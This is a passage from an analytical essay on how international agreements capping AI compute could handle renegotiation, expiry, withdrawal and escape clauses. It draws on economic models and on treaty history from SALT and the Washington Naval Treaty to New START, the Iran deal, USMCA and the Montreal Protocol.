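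The parties could leave the caps unchanged for three or four years, but they would have to revise the inspection rate much more often, because the monitoring needed to deter a secret breach rises month by month in Gan's model.

### When learning ends an agreement

*Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2023) models two parties who know that an agreement favours one of them but not which one. Payoffs arrive at random, and more often for the favoured party. Either party can end the agreement for both by leaving. Each joins if it is hopeful enough that it is the favoured one, and leaves once the evidence convinces it otherwise. Such agreements generally last longer or end sooner than would be best for the two together. A party leaves sooner when the evidence is clearer. The paper cites the World Trade Organization as a real case, where the United States came to believe that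 dispute rulings treated it unfairly and disabled a system it had helped to create.

Learning is harmful there because the parties can act on it only by leaving. Koremenos's states can change the terms instead, so they benefit from knowing more. A compute agreement is likely to produce a lot of information, since inspectors would count chips and both governments would see the totals. If withdrawal were the only way to act on those totals, accurate reports could make the agreement end sooner. Vaguer reports might help it last longer, but they would make secret breaches harder to catch. The parties can keep the accurate reports if they have a working procedure for revising the terms.

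Koremenos also assumes that the states know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. This is a fair assumption for chip production, for which analysts can at least give a range for 2030, but a poor one for what advanced AI will do. *Stable Agreements* illustrates the difficulty with a die hidden in a bag. If nobody knows how many sides it has, nobody can say whether a seven is possible. The world after advanced AI may also be very unfamiliar to people who draft agreements before it, and a fast transition would make both problems worse. Reviews should therefore have authority to change what the agreement limits as well as the numbers. If a new training method let developers build dangerous systems with few chips, a review that could change only the 10 million and 3 million figures could not address the danger.

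## What states do before a known renegotiation date

When a review is scheduled, both governments know years ahead when their bargaining strength will matter most. The dependent state can speed up its chip factories and stockpile memory, machines and spare parts, which a cap on AI chips doesn't cover. The supplier can refuse any concession that it couldn't take back. Both can spend heavily on these preparations without making the agreement more valuable. Economists have analyzed a similar problem in climate talks, where the incentive is the opposite.

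### Why countries build too little before climate talks

Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) models countries that repeatedly decide how much clean technology to build and how much greenhouse gas to emit. Agreements in the model cap emissions but leave investment to each government, partly because nobody could check every detail of another country's research policy.

The countries in the model value energy equally, so their negotiations leave each with the same amount. Suppose two countries agree on emissions that allow 150 units of fossil energy between them, and one has already built enough wind power for 40 units and the other for 10. Together they have 200 units, so each gets 100. The first country therefore receives an emission allowance for 60 units, and the second receives one for 90. If the first country had built 10 more units of wind power, each country would get 105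 and the first country's allowance would fall to 55. It would have paid for 10 more units but gained only 5, or only 1 if ten countries were negotiating.

A country that has invested little in clean technology can refuse to sign a climate agreement until a country that has invested more takes on most of the emissions cuts. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and governments that foresee it invest less before they negotiate. Short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement, especially when clean technology is expensive and long-lasting and many countries take part. Promising not to negotiate doesn't solve the problem, because all the countries gain from a deal once they have invested.

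Longer agreements reduce the hold-up problem. If the caps cover many periods, each country invests the right amount until the last one, when the next talks approach. Harstad therefore recommends tighter caps near the end, since a country with a small emission allowance has more reason to build clean technology. For the same reason, a short agreement should demand deeper cuts than a long one. More uncertainty about the climate favours shorter terms, and a more severe hold-up problem favours longer ones.

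The drawbacks of short agreements can also persuade countries to join. In a standard model, at most three countries join a climate agreement, because the others do better by staying out and benefiting from the members' cuts. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) lets the members choose how long their agreement lasts. If an expected member stays out, the rest may sign only a short agreement, hoping it will join next time. They then build less clean technology and emit more, which also hurts the absent country. This makes staying out less attractive, so an agreement can keep more members. Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members if clean technology and energy savings become more expensive at the same rate and each country weights the next period 90 percent as much as the current one.

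### Why the incentive reverses for chips

The extra wind power in the example gives the two countries 10 more units of energy, but the builder keeps only 5, so countries build too little clean technology before climate talks. A chip factory built under a cap gives the two states nothing extra to share, because the dependent state may not run more chips than the cap allows. But the factory improves the dependent state's outside option, and so its share at the next review, which leads it to build too many factories before chip talks. Some factories would be worth building anyway, to replace worn-out chips or to insure against a cutoff. The excess is whatever the state builds only to improve its terms.

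Harstad's advice to use longer terms also applies to compute agreements, since a longer term postpones the contest over chips. Tightening caps near the end, which Harstad also advises, would not work here, because a state can replace emissions with clean energy but can't replace permission to run chips with a factory. A tighter cap would only give the dependent state more reason to leave.

Harstad also recommends that old commitments stay in force while countries negotiate new ones. In climate talks, low initial caps then put pressure on any country that has built little clean technology, and the parties can relax the caps once everyone has invested. Under a compute cap, the same rule would weaken the motive to build chip factories, because extra factories don't let the dependent state run more chips if the old limits survive failed talks. The factories help the state only if it can credibly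 threaten to leave the agreement.

A short agreement also reverses the incentive to join. If the United States and China signed one and the Netherlands stayed outside, China would want more chip-making machines before the next talks. Dutch companies could sell them, which would make staying out more profitable than before.

### What a factory programme must add to pay for itself

In the 100-a-year example, suppose the terms are fixed until a review in year 4, after which the two states divide each year's surplus evenly. Before the review, the dependent state spends 6 on extra factories, which raise its outside option by x from year 4 on. Its half of the surplus falls by x/2, so its total payoff rises by x/2 a year. Over the three years from the review it gains 1.5x, so the factories pay for themselves if x is at least 4, which is one year of normal growth in its outside option. If the government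 counts the gains through year 14, x only needs to be about 1.

The result depends on how the states divide the surplus.

| Part of the surplus that goes to the dependent state | Its yearly gain for each 1 added to its outside option | What a programme costing 6 must add to pay off in three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, as under the minimal-change rule from year 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 2.7 |
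| Half | 0.5 | 4 |
| All | 0 | It never pays off |

The minimal-change rule makes the supplier most willing to sign, but it also gives the dependent state the strongest reason to improve its outside option. Giving the dependent state the whole surplus removes that reason but gives the supplier an equally strong reason to improve its own outside option, because the supplier's share would then depend only on that option. Changing the split can only move the incentive from one state to the other.

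Under an even split, both states may end up building. Suppose each can spend 6 to raise its outside option by 6, and each counts only the three years after the review. If only one builds, it gains 9, or 3 after costs, and its rival loses 9. If both build, their shares stay the same and each loses the 6 it spent. So each does better by building, whatever the other does. Building also shortens the agreement. If the dependent state alone adds 4 to its outside option, the surplus runs out in year 13 instead of year 15.

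### The cruise missile and SALT II

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both sides expected to negotiate a successor. Within a month the Pentagon proposed a new long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless weapon that flies low to avoid radar. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken 1980) finds clear evidence that officials wanted it partly as a bargaining chip. The Soviet Union had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and the officials thought it would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable.

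Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also made new weapons a condition of his support for SALT I. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that Laird would not back ratification unless he got what he wanted on the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine, according to a transcript published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

By early 1975, the Soviet Union was deeply concerned about the cruise missile. But the American military and its NATO allies had begun to find uses for it, which left American negotiators less free to trade it away. Huisken writes that the issue of the missile repeatedly halted the talks. SALT II, signed in June 1979, allowed each side to arm 120 aircraft with long-range cruise missiles without giving up any multiple-warhead missiles. Its ban on deploying long-range versions launched from land or sea lasted only until the end of 1981. By then the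 Soviet Union was testing its own air-launched cruise missile, which Huisken thinks it decided to develop in about 1975 or 1976. The US Senate never ratified SALT II.

A former participant in the talks wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* that supporters had called virtually every American strategic weapon of the SALT decade a bargaining chip. The United States deployed all of them in quantity except missile defences, which the two sides agreed to limit. Missile defences had faced such strong domestic opposition that their funding barely passed the Senate.

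The Interim Agreement also pushed competition into what it did not limit. It capped launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Kieninger (2016) recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger expected the American lead in warheads to last throughout the agreement. The Soviet Union began deploying multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. A cap on AI chips would similarly leave states free to compete in building factories.

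The record doesn't prove that the expected talks caused the build-up. Laird believed the Soviet Union was seeking superiority, and the Pentagon's research chief worried that Soviet defences might stop ballistic missiles, so the United States might have built the cruise missile anyway. But the talks gave the missile's supporters an argument when, as Huisken notes, neither Laird nor the research chief had a convincing military rationale.

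### What the supplier holds back

The US has already treated chip controls as something to trade. It banned exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025, on the day it raised tariffs on China to 125 percent. When it reversed the ban, officials said for the first time that it had been a bargaining chip from the start, according to Rhodium Group. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested the reversal was a trade for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Before a scheduled review, a supplier state could add controls just to have something to give up.

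The supplier would be more cautious about permanent concessions. If the supplier in the 100-a-year example sold tools that raised the dependent state's outside option by 2 from year 4 on, an even split would reduce the supplier's share by 1 a year, or 11 in total by the end of year 14. A temporary limit can also become the starting point for the next talks. Huisken reports that American critics of SALT II feared this would happen with the limits due to expire in 1981, which the Soviet Union openly expected to extend.

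A supplier would therefore prefer to offer what it can withdraw, such as remote access to data centres or licences that officials grant one sale at a time. Bauerle Danzman (2026) writes in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the American switch to case-by-case review in January 2026 turned every chip export into a negotiation. The dependent state can't rely on such supplies, so it has more reason to build its own factories.

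### Ways to weaken the incentive

The drafters could fix a path of future terms at signing. In the 100-a-year example, they could write the even-split shares for all 15 years into the treaty, so that the dependent state's share rises from 35 by 3 a year however many factories it builds. A programme that added 4 to its outside option would then gain it nothing until year 12, when leaving would become the better choice. The path offers less protection over time because the dependent state's gain from staying rather than leaving shrinks by 1 a year. The drafters would also have to guess the pace of chip production years ahead, and the supplier would have to agree in writing to a falling share.

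A limit on chip production would address the cause directly. Inspectors could count factories and lithography machines, but checking research on new tools would be much harder, so competition might move there. The dependent state would also give up its insurance against a cutoff. It would probably demand a guaranteed supply, but a reserve of chips large enough to reassure it would also help it break the cap. In an agreement among many states, the limit could also discourage participation. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, when an agreement covers only emissions, members underinvest before talks, which leaves countries worse off if they stay out. When the agreement also covers investment, members no longer underinvest, and most countries prefer to stay out.

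Irregular reviews would make it harder to time a build-up, but they would mostly affect quick measures. *Participation and duration of environmental agreements: Investment lags matter*, a response to Battaglini and Harstad, finds that countries underinvest before climate talks only in technology that takes a long time to build, because they can add quicker technology once they know the new terms. Chip factories also take years to build, and they strengthen a state whenever the review comes, so a surprise date would do little to discourage building them. It might discourage a last-minute rush for foreign memory, although a state that feared a cutoff would stockpile early. If a review were instead triggered by an event, such as domestic output passing 1 million H100-equivalents a year, the dependent state could bring it forward by building faster.

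A floor under each side's allowance would limit what either could lose at a review, which might make the supplier readier to sign, but it works only if it is low enough that the terms can keep changing. Suppose the treaty guaranteed the supplier at least 45 in the 100-a-year example. An even split would reach that floor in year 7 and leave the dependent state with 55. By year 9 the dependent state could get 56 on its own, so it would leave. The supplier would then collect 644 over the 15 years, instead of the 660 it would get with no floor.

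### Whether the dependent state would build anyway

If China is already building chip factories as fast as it can, a review date can't make it build faster. Bauerle Danzman argues that Beijing spent decades developing its chip industry because it expected the United States to use its technological position coercively. Rhodium Group expects Chinese firms to keep supporting domestic chips even when they can buy American ones, as a hedge against another crackdown. More money would do little to quickly relieve the shortages of advanced memory and lithography machines. In the example, China might spend 6 and add much less than 4.

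This is a good reply for factories, at least for the next few years. It is weaker for stockpiles, since a government can buy memory and spare parts ahead of a particular date. It is also based on comparing a scheduled review with no agreement at all. Beijing might slow its factory programme under an agreement with firm terms and a reliable supply of foreign chips, and a coming review would give it a reason not to. That slowdown is far from certain, since China rationed the H200 even after Washington allowed its sale.

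The reply also leaves out the supplier. American chip policy has changed several times since 2025, so a review date could easily affect it. Washington might delay concessions, or add controls that it could then trade away, even if Chinese factories grew at the same pace as before.

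## Expiry, automatic continuation and withdrawal

If a review fails, the default rule determines what happens to the old limits, and therefore which side can accept a failure of the talks.

Suppose that in the 100-a-year example the two states split the surplus evenly, which gives the supplier 65 and the dependent state 35, and review the agreement in year 3. By then the supplier could get 44 on its own and the dependent state 32. If the agreement lapses when the talks fail, the two would lose a combined 24 by not agreeing, and dividing that surplus evenly gives them 56 and 44. If the old terms continue instead, the supplier loses nothing when the talks fail. The dependent state can't credibly threaten to leave, because it would drop from 35 to 32, so the split stays at 65 and 35.

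The threat becomes credible in year 4, when the dependent state's outside option reaches 36. Even then, the supplier only has to match that outside option, which rises by 4 a year. Automatic continuation therefore leads to the minimal-change rule, while yearly expiry leads to the yearly even split. Over 15 years the supplier collects 744 under continuation and 660 under yearly expiry. The two states produce 1,500 together in both cases, so changing the default from continuation to yearly expiry moves 84 from the supplier to the dependent state.

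Automatic continuation also prevents accidental expiry. If a government misses a deadline because of an election or an unrelated dispute, the old limits stay in force, so the delay doesn't end an agreement that both sides want.

### How four agreements met their deadlines

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Under Article XXIII, it ran until the end of 1936 and then continued automatically until two years after any party gave notice of termination. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five powers and obliged them to hold a conference within a year.

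Japan wanted equality, but the old ratio would stay in force if talks failed, so the Americans and the British had little reason to agree. Preliminary talks in 1934 got nowhere. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. It walked out of the conference in January 1936 when the others again refused equality. Both sides used the notice period to prepare. Japanese designers drew up the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit, and Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended.

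Leaving the Washington Naval Treaty probably hurt Japan. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto reportedly argued that the treaty's ratio of warship tonnage restrained the Americans, with their much larger shipyards, more than it restrained Japan. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70 percent expansion of the US Navy, which Japan could not match. China could make the same mistake by leaving a compute cap as soon as its own factories could make enough chips to reach it.

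New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had the opposite default. It would expire after ten years unless the parties agreed to extend it, which they could do by no more than five years (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). The treaty took effect in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. The parties agreed to the full five-year extension two days before the first term ran out. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the limits for one more year if the United States did too, but the governments reached no agreement, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. With the extension used up, the treaty gave them no simple way to keep the limits legally in force, even if both had wanted to.

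The first START treaty expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START took effect, and inspectors had no right to visit missile bases during the gap. Neither side could have built a new arsenal in 14 months. In Gan's model, though, a follower needs at most 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so a gap of the same length in AI inspections would be long enough for a secret programme to succeed.

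The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 had staggered sunsets. The main limits on Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to last ten years, the cap on its uranium stockpile 15, and monitoring of its uranium mines 25. The United Nations arms embargo ended after five years. Staggering spreads out the bargaining, since the terms don't all end on one date. It also makes a deal easy to criticize. When President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, he complained that Iran could comply fully and still be close to a bomb once the limits expired. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

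The deal also had a default rule known as snapback. Normally Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions on Iran. But under Security Council Resolution 2231, a party that accused Iran of serious non-compliance could start a 30-day clock, after which the old sanctions would return unless the Council had voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions would therefore return if any permanent member vetoed keeping them lifted.

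The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Their right to do so would have expired on 18 October, which gave them a reason to act before then. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. The snapback rule decided the vote in the Council, but Iran, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force.

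A chip supplier could ask for a similar clause, under which export controls would return after a complaint unless a joint commission voted to keep them lifted. The threat would weaken as chip dependence fell, which would tempt the supplier to use it early, as the Europeans did.

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) took effect on 1 July 2020 with a 16-year term and a joint review after six years. If all three governments confirm at the review that they want to extend it, a new 16-year term begins. If any of them declines, the original term keeps running and the three must review the agreement every year.

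The United States declined to renew its trade pact with Canada and Mexico on 1 July 2026. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said it had not agreed to renew the pact "in its current form" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US refuses to extend North America trade pact in current form*). The pact, which Canada calls CUSMA, will now go through annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). It stays in force until 2036 unless the three countries agree to extend it (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*). By November it was still unrenewed, and the United States was taxing about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 percent (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*).

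This design gives ten years' warning, which suits slow investments such as data centres and chip factories. It also favours a party that can tolerate uncertainty. Every year without renewal shortens the period companies can plan for, and Canada and Mexico suffer more because they send most of their exports to the United States. A single refusal does Washington little harm and reopens the bargaining every year. In a compute agreement, a state that expected to be stronger next year would have the same reason to withhold confirmation.

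### Leaving without an exit clause

Some agreements have no clause on expiry or withdrawal. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 agreements. Helfer reports that nearly all the human rights agreements in the sample had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on treaty design, found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of a larger sample. Only 13 agreements in that sample, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limited term.

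The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for leaving a treaty. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, although it treats many of the rules as binding custom. Under Article 54, a state can leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit provision, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and the party must give 12 months' notice.

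Article 56 was a compromise. In a 1963 report, the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock listed treaties that states had an implied right to leave, such as trade agreements and alliances, and treaties that should continue indefinitely, such as disarmament treaties. The Convention's drafters dropped his lists and kept the vaguer test. A compute cap would resemble a disarmament treaty more than a trade agreement, so without an exit clause, a party would have a weak case for leaving.

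In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN committee that oversees the covenant concluded that no party could withdraw, and the UN Secretary-General said withdrawal would require the consent of all other parties. According to Helfer, North Korea seems to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report to the committee.

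Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they have yet to perform. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that legal scholars disagree about whether the article is valid and usable in practice.

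A fall in chip dependence would be a poor ground for such a claim. Both governments already expect it, and a treaty that scheduled reviews because of it would show that they had foreseen it. The change also wouldn't transform what China had to do, since a limit of 3 million H100-equivalents requires the same restraint whether the chips come from Taiwan or Shanghai. The cap would become a worse bargain for China, but that isn't a ground for withdrawal under Article 62.

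The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1997. Hungary wanted to abandon a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube, citing the end of communism, the project's weaker economics and new environmental knowledge. The court found that the environmental developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty contained articles designed to accommodate change. By the same reasoning, a working revision procedure in a compute agreement would further weaken a claim of changed circumstances.

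China might have a better claim if the pace of change was unexpected, for example if a new method made advanced AI possible without specialised chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests another likely ground, which is that a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This ground would also fail the test if the drafters had discussed that possibility. Since no court could force either government to stay, the legal argument would mainly affect how the Netherlands, Japan and others judged the departure.

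### Extraordinary events

Most treaties with exit clauses let a state leave without giving reasons. Arms control treaties usually require the withdrawing state to declare that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the state itself decides whether they have.

The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted American and Soviet missile defences since 1972 and had no end date. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Bush argued that it prevented the United States from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. These developments were gradual and involved no breach by Russia. If they qualified as extraordinary, a government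 could call a shift in chip production extraordinary too. The day after the treaty ended, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

North Korea used the same kind of clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Finke notes that many governments, including the American one, do not recognise the withdrawal and consider North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

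The drafters of a compute agreement could prevent a repeat with one sentence providing that a suspended notice has no effect and that a new one must run for the full notice period. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect but has no rule on suspending one.

The parties would also have to decide what a departing state may keep. If the supplier sold chips as part of the agreement, the buyer could leave with them. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. A similar clause could keep chips bought under the agreement open to inspection after their owner leaves, though the supplier would have few ways to enforce it.

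States leave treaties less often than these cases might suggest. A 2005 study that Helfer describes found 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, concentrated in 191 of 5,416 agreements (3.5 percent). Some states withdrew to gain bargaining power. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 to force changes in the organization's conduct, then returned in 1980. An exit clause can therefore act as an unscheduled review, available to the party whose departure would hurt the others most.

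### What a temporary escape should cost

Neither the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe nor New START had an escape clause, but Russia suspended its participation in both. An escape clause would have set conditions for suspension, an end date, and what the suspending state owed in return.

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) explain why the penalty for using an escape clause matters. In their model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low. Each year an unpredictable shock changes how strongly domestic companies press for protection, and so how much a government would gain by breaking the agreement. That government can comply, invoke the escape clause and accept a penalty, or cheat, which ends cooperation permanently.

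Suppose cooperation is worth 3 units a year more to each state than a breakdown, and each state values a given year at 90 percent of the year before. Future cooperation is then worth about 27 today. A government would gain 5 by breaking the limits in a normal year and 40 in a bad year. With no escape clause, it complies in normal years but breaks the limits in the first bad year, ending the agreement, because 40 is more than 27. An escape clause with a penalty of 10 prevents this. The government still complies in normal years, because the penalty exceeds the gain of 5. In a bad year it pays the penalty, breaks the limits for a year and then returns to compliance.

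In this example, a workable penalty has to be between 5 and about 27. At 3, the government would escape every year and the agreement would achieve nothing. At 30, the government would rather cheat than pay, so the agreement would break down in the first bad year, as it would without a clause. No outside authority has to collect the penalty, because a state pays to keep the agreement. The institution only has to confirm to the others that the state has paid.

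Trade rules fit this pattern. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They preferred easier measures, such as duties on goods sold below cost, which they imposed more than 2,000 times after 1970. Negotiators then tried to draw governments back to the main clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of each use.

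Rosendorff and Milner suggest that arms control agreements lack escape clauses because domestic pressure on them is weaker and less erratic than in trade. Domestic pressure on a compute cap may be more like that in trade, because companies sell chips and AI services to the public. AI developers would also lobby against a cap much harder than any industry lobbied against warhead limits.

Exceeding a compute limit under an escape clause is harder to undo than imposing a temporary tariff. A government can lift a tariff, but a state that runs 4 million H100-equivalents for a year and then returns to 3 million keeps every system it trained. The most natural penalty is repayment in compute, for example a year at 2 million after the year at 4 million. If early progress speeds up later research, an equal repayment would be too small, and two years at 2 million might be closer to adequate. Inspectors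 would also have to check that the surplus chips stayed idle during repayment.

Rosendorff and Milner study two identical countries and leave open what happens when one absorbs shocks more easily than the other. They expect that the one that absorbs them more easily would want a higher penalty for using an escape clause, and that a country that domestic interests can easily capture would want a lower one. An American government under pressure from its own AI companies might therefore ask for a lower penalty.

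### How much notice a compute agreement needs

Helfer reports that 12 months and 6 months were the most common notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. According to Finke, four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten agreements require more. In later work, Koremenos found longer notice periods in treaties where states are tempted to cheat. Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that treaties where a state may later regret its promise tend to have longer waiting periods, during which no state may leave. A compute agreement would face both the temptation to cheat and the risk of later regret.

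The Paris Agreement on climate change combines a three-year waiting period, counted from the agreement's start, with 12 months' notice of withdrawal. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined, and the United States was outside for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). Four years later Trump gave notice again, and by then the waiting period no longer applied.

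A waiting period protects an agreement against a change of government but does little about a steady shift in power. In the fixed 70/30 split, the dependent state wants to leave in year 3. A three-year waiting period followed by a year's notice would keep it in until year 4, and it would lose 2 as a result. A notice requirement alone would not delay it, because it could foresee when it would want to leave and give notice a year earlier.

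To work out how long notice should be, start with what the remaining state needs. All parties must keep to the limits during the notice period, including the one that is leaving. Let D be the number of months the remaining state takes to decide on a response, R the months it then needs to build a large data centre, and L the months the departing state needs to finish its own after it is free of the limits. To be ready as soon as its rival, the remaining state needs notice of at least

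D + R − L months

The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months, according to Epoch AI figures that Finke uses. The table assumes that the remaining state takes two months to decide.

| Position of the departing state when its notice ends | Notice needed if the remaining state builds in 4 months | Notice needed if it builds in 12 months |
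| --- | --- | --- |
| Its new data centre is finished | 6 months | 14 months |
| It starts building then and needs 4 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| It starts building then and needs 12 months | None | 2 months |

Drafters can't know which state will leave or how fast it will build, so the safe notice period for withdrawal is 14 months. Ten months is enough if the agreement also bans construction beyond the cap and inspectors can see the sites. The usual 12 months falls between the two.

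The calculation holds only if the remaining state can start building when it receives notice. If the construction ban still applied to it until the notice period ended, it could use that time only to plan. The agreement should therefore let that state build extra capacity, but not switch it on, as soon as its rival announces its withdrawal.

Chips may matter more than buildings. To go from 3 million H100-equivalents to 6 million, state B would need about four gigawatts of new capacity at the H100's power consumption, which means several large sites at once. It would also need 3 million more chips, which would take three years to make at 1 million a year. But if the cap counted only installed chips, B could stockpile the extra chips in warehouses before giving notice. The cap should therefore count every chip a state owns, and inspectors should also track finished dies and memory.

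Notice periods can also be too long. Helfer warns in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that overly onerous exit terms may keep states from signing, or lead them to violate the agreement when compliance becomes burdensome. After a year of Gan's pause, a secret programme would need less than nine months to catch up with the leader. A state that had to give 14 months' notice might therefore decide that cheating was quicker, despite the risk of discovery.

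Finke recommends a shorter notice period of four months because of a different danger. A state outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to match the members and begin to build, perhaps finishing in four months, and the members must be able to leave before it overtakes them. In this scenario, the notice can safely be no longer than the construction time, whereas a rival's departure requires it to be at least that long.

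One notice period can't suit both ordinary withdrawal and a response to an outsider's buildup. The agreement could require 12 to 14 months' notice for ordinary withdrawal and allow a faster response, such as a temporary rise in both sides' limits, if inspectors confirmed that an outsider had passed a set number of chips. Members could then respond to the outsider without leaving the agreement. The naval powers of the 1930s used escalator clauses for a similar purpose.

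## How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits without a new treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have revised its limits at seven meetings since 1990. Governments did not have to ratify any of the revisions, and no state has had to leave the treaty to get its limits changed. Under the Protocol, agreed in 1987, states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty at first, and it now has 198 parties.

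### Article 2(9), step by step

The Protocol caps each country's yearly production and consumption of each group of chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Paragraph 9 of Article 2 lets a meeting of the parties change the amounts and dates. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 2* has the current wording.

Under Article 6, the parties must assess the limits at least every four years in light of current science, technology and economics, and must base any adjustment on these assessments. They have set up standing panels of experts to help. The technology panel alone has more than 150 unpaid members and writes up to 18 reports a year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

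The treaty's secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote, and the proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties.

The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all governments of the result. The new limit binds every party six months later, unless the decision sets a different date. A government that can't accept the new limit can't opt out of it and can only leave the Protocol. Leaving requires a year's notice and is possible only after four years under the Protocol's limits.

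For example, the parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, a change takes about 14 months from proposal to binding limit. That is quick for a treaty but slow for AI, since Gan's follower needs only 12 months to catch up with a paused leader.

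### What the parties can change only by amendment

Article 2(9) covers only chemicals that the Protocol already controls. To add a new one, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties sometimes adopt adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting, as they did in Montreal in 1997.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 shows how much slower ratification is. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, to the protocol. It took effect in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the 198 parties had joined by November 2026, ten years after its adoption.

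Amendments can also leave states with different obligations under one treaty. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, reports that of 20 substances newly listed in the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, Australia has accepted none, India eight and China 11. According to the survey, some analysts worry that easier amendment procedures could bind states without their consent, especially states with few diplomats, while others welcome a way around the need for unanimity.

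The Protocol deals with part of this problem by restricting trade. Parties must ban trade in controlled chemicals with outsiders, and since the 1990 amendment a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. A government that refuses an amendment may therefore lose its foreign suppliers.

In a compute agreement, raising state B's cap would be an adjustment, but extending the agreement from AI chips to lithography machines would be an amendment. The drafters would have to decide which future changes count as adjustments and which as amendments, and a government that feared being outvoted would want few limits to be adjustable.

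### The 1990 change in who could block

Under the original Article 2, as published on UNEP's site, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, who together had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave too much power to the largest users, according to UNEP's *2012* (2012), a history of the treaty for its 25th anniversary. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties.

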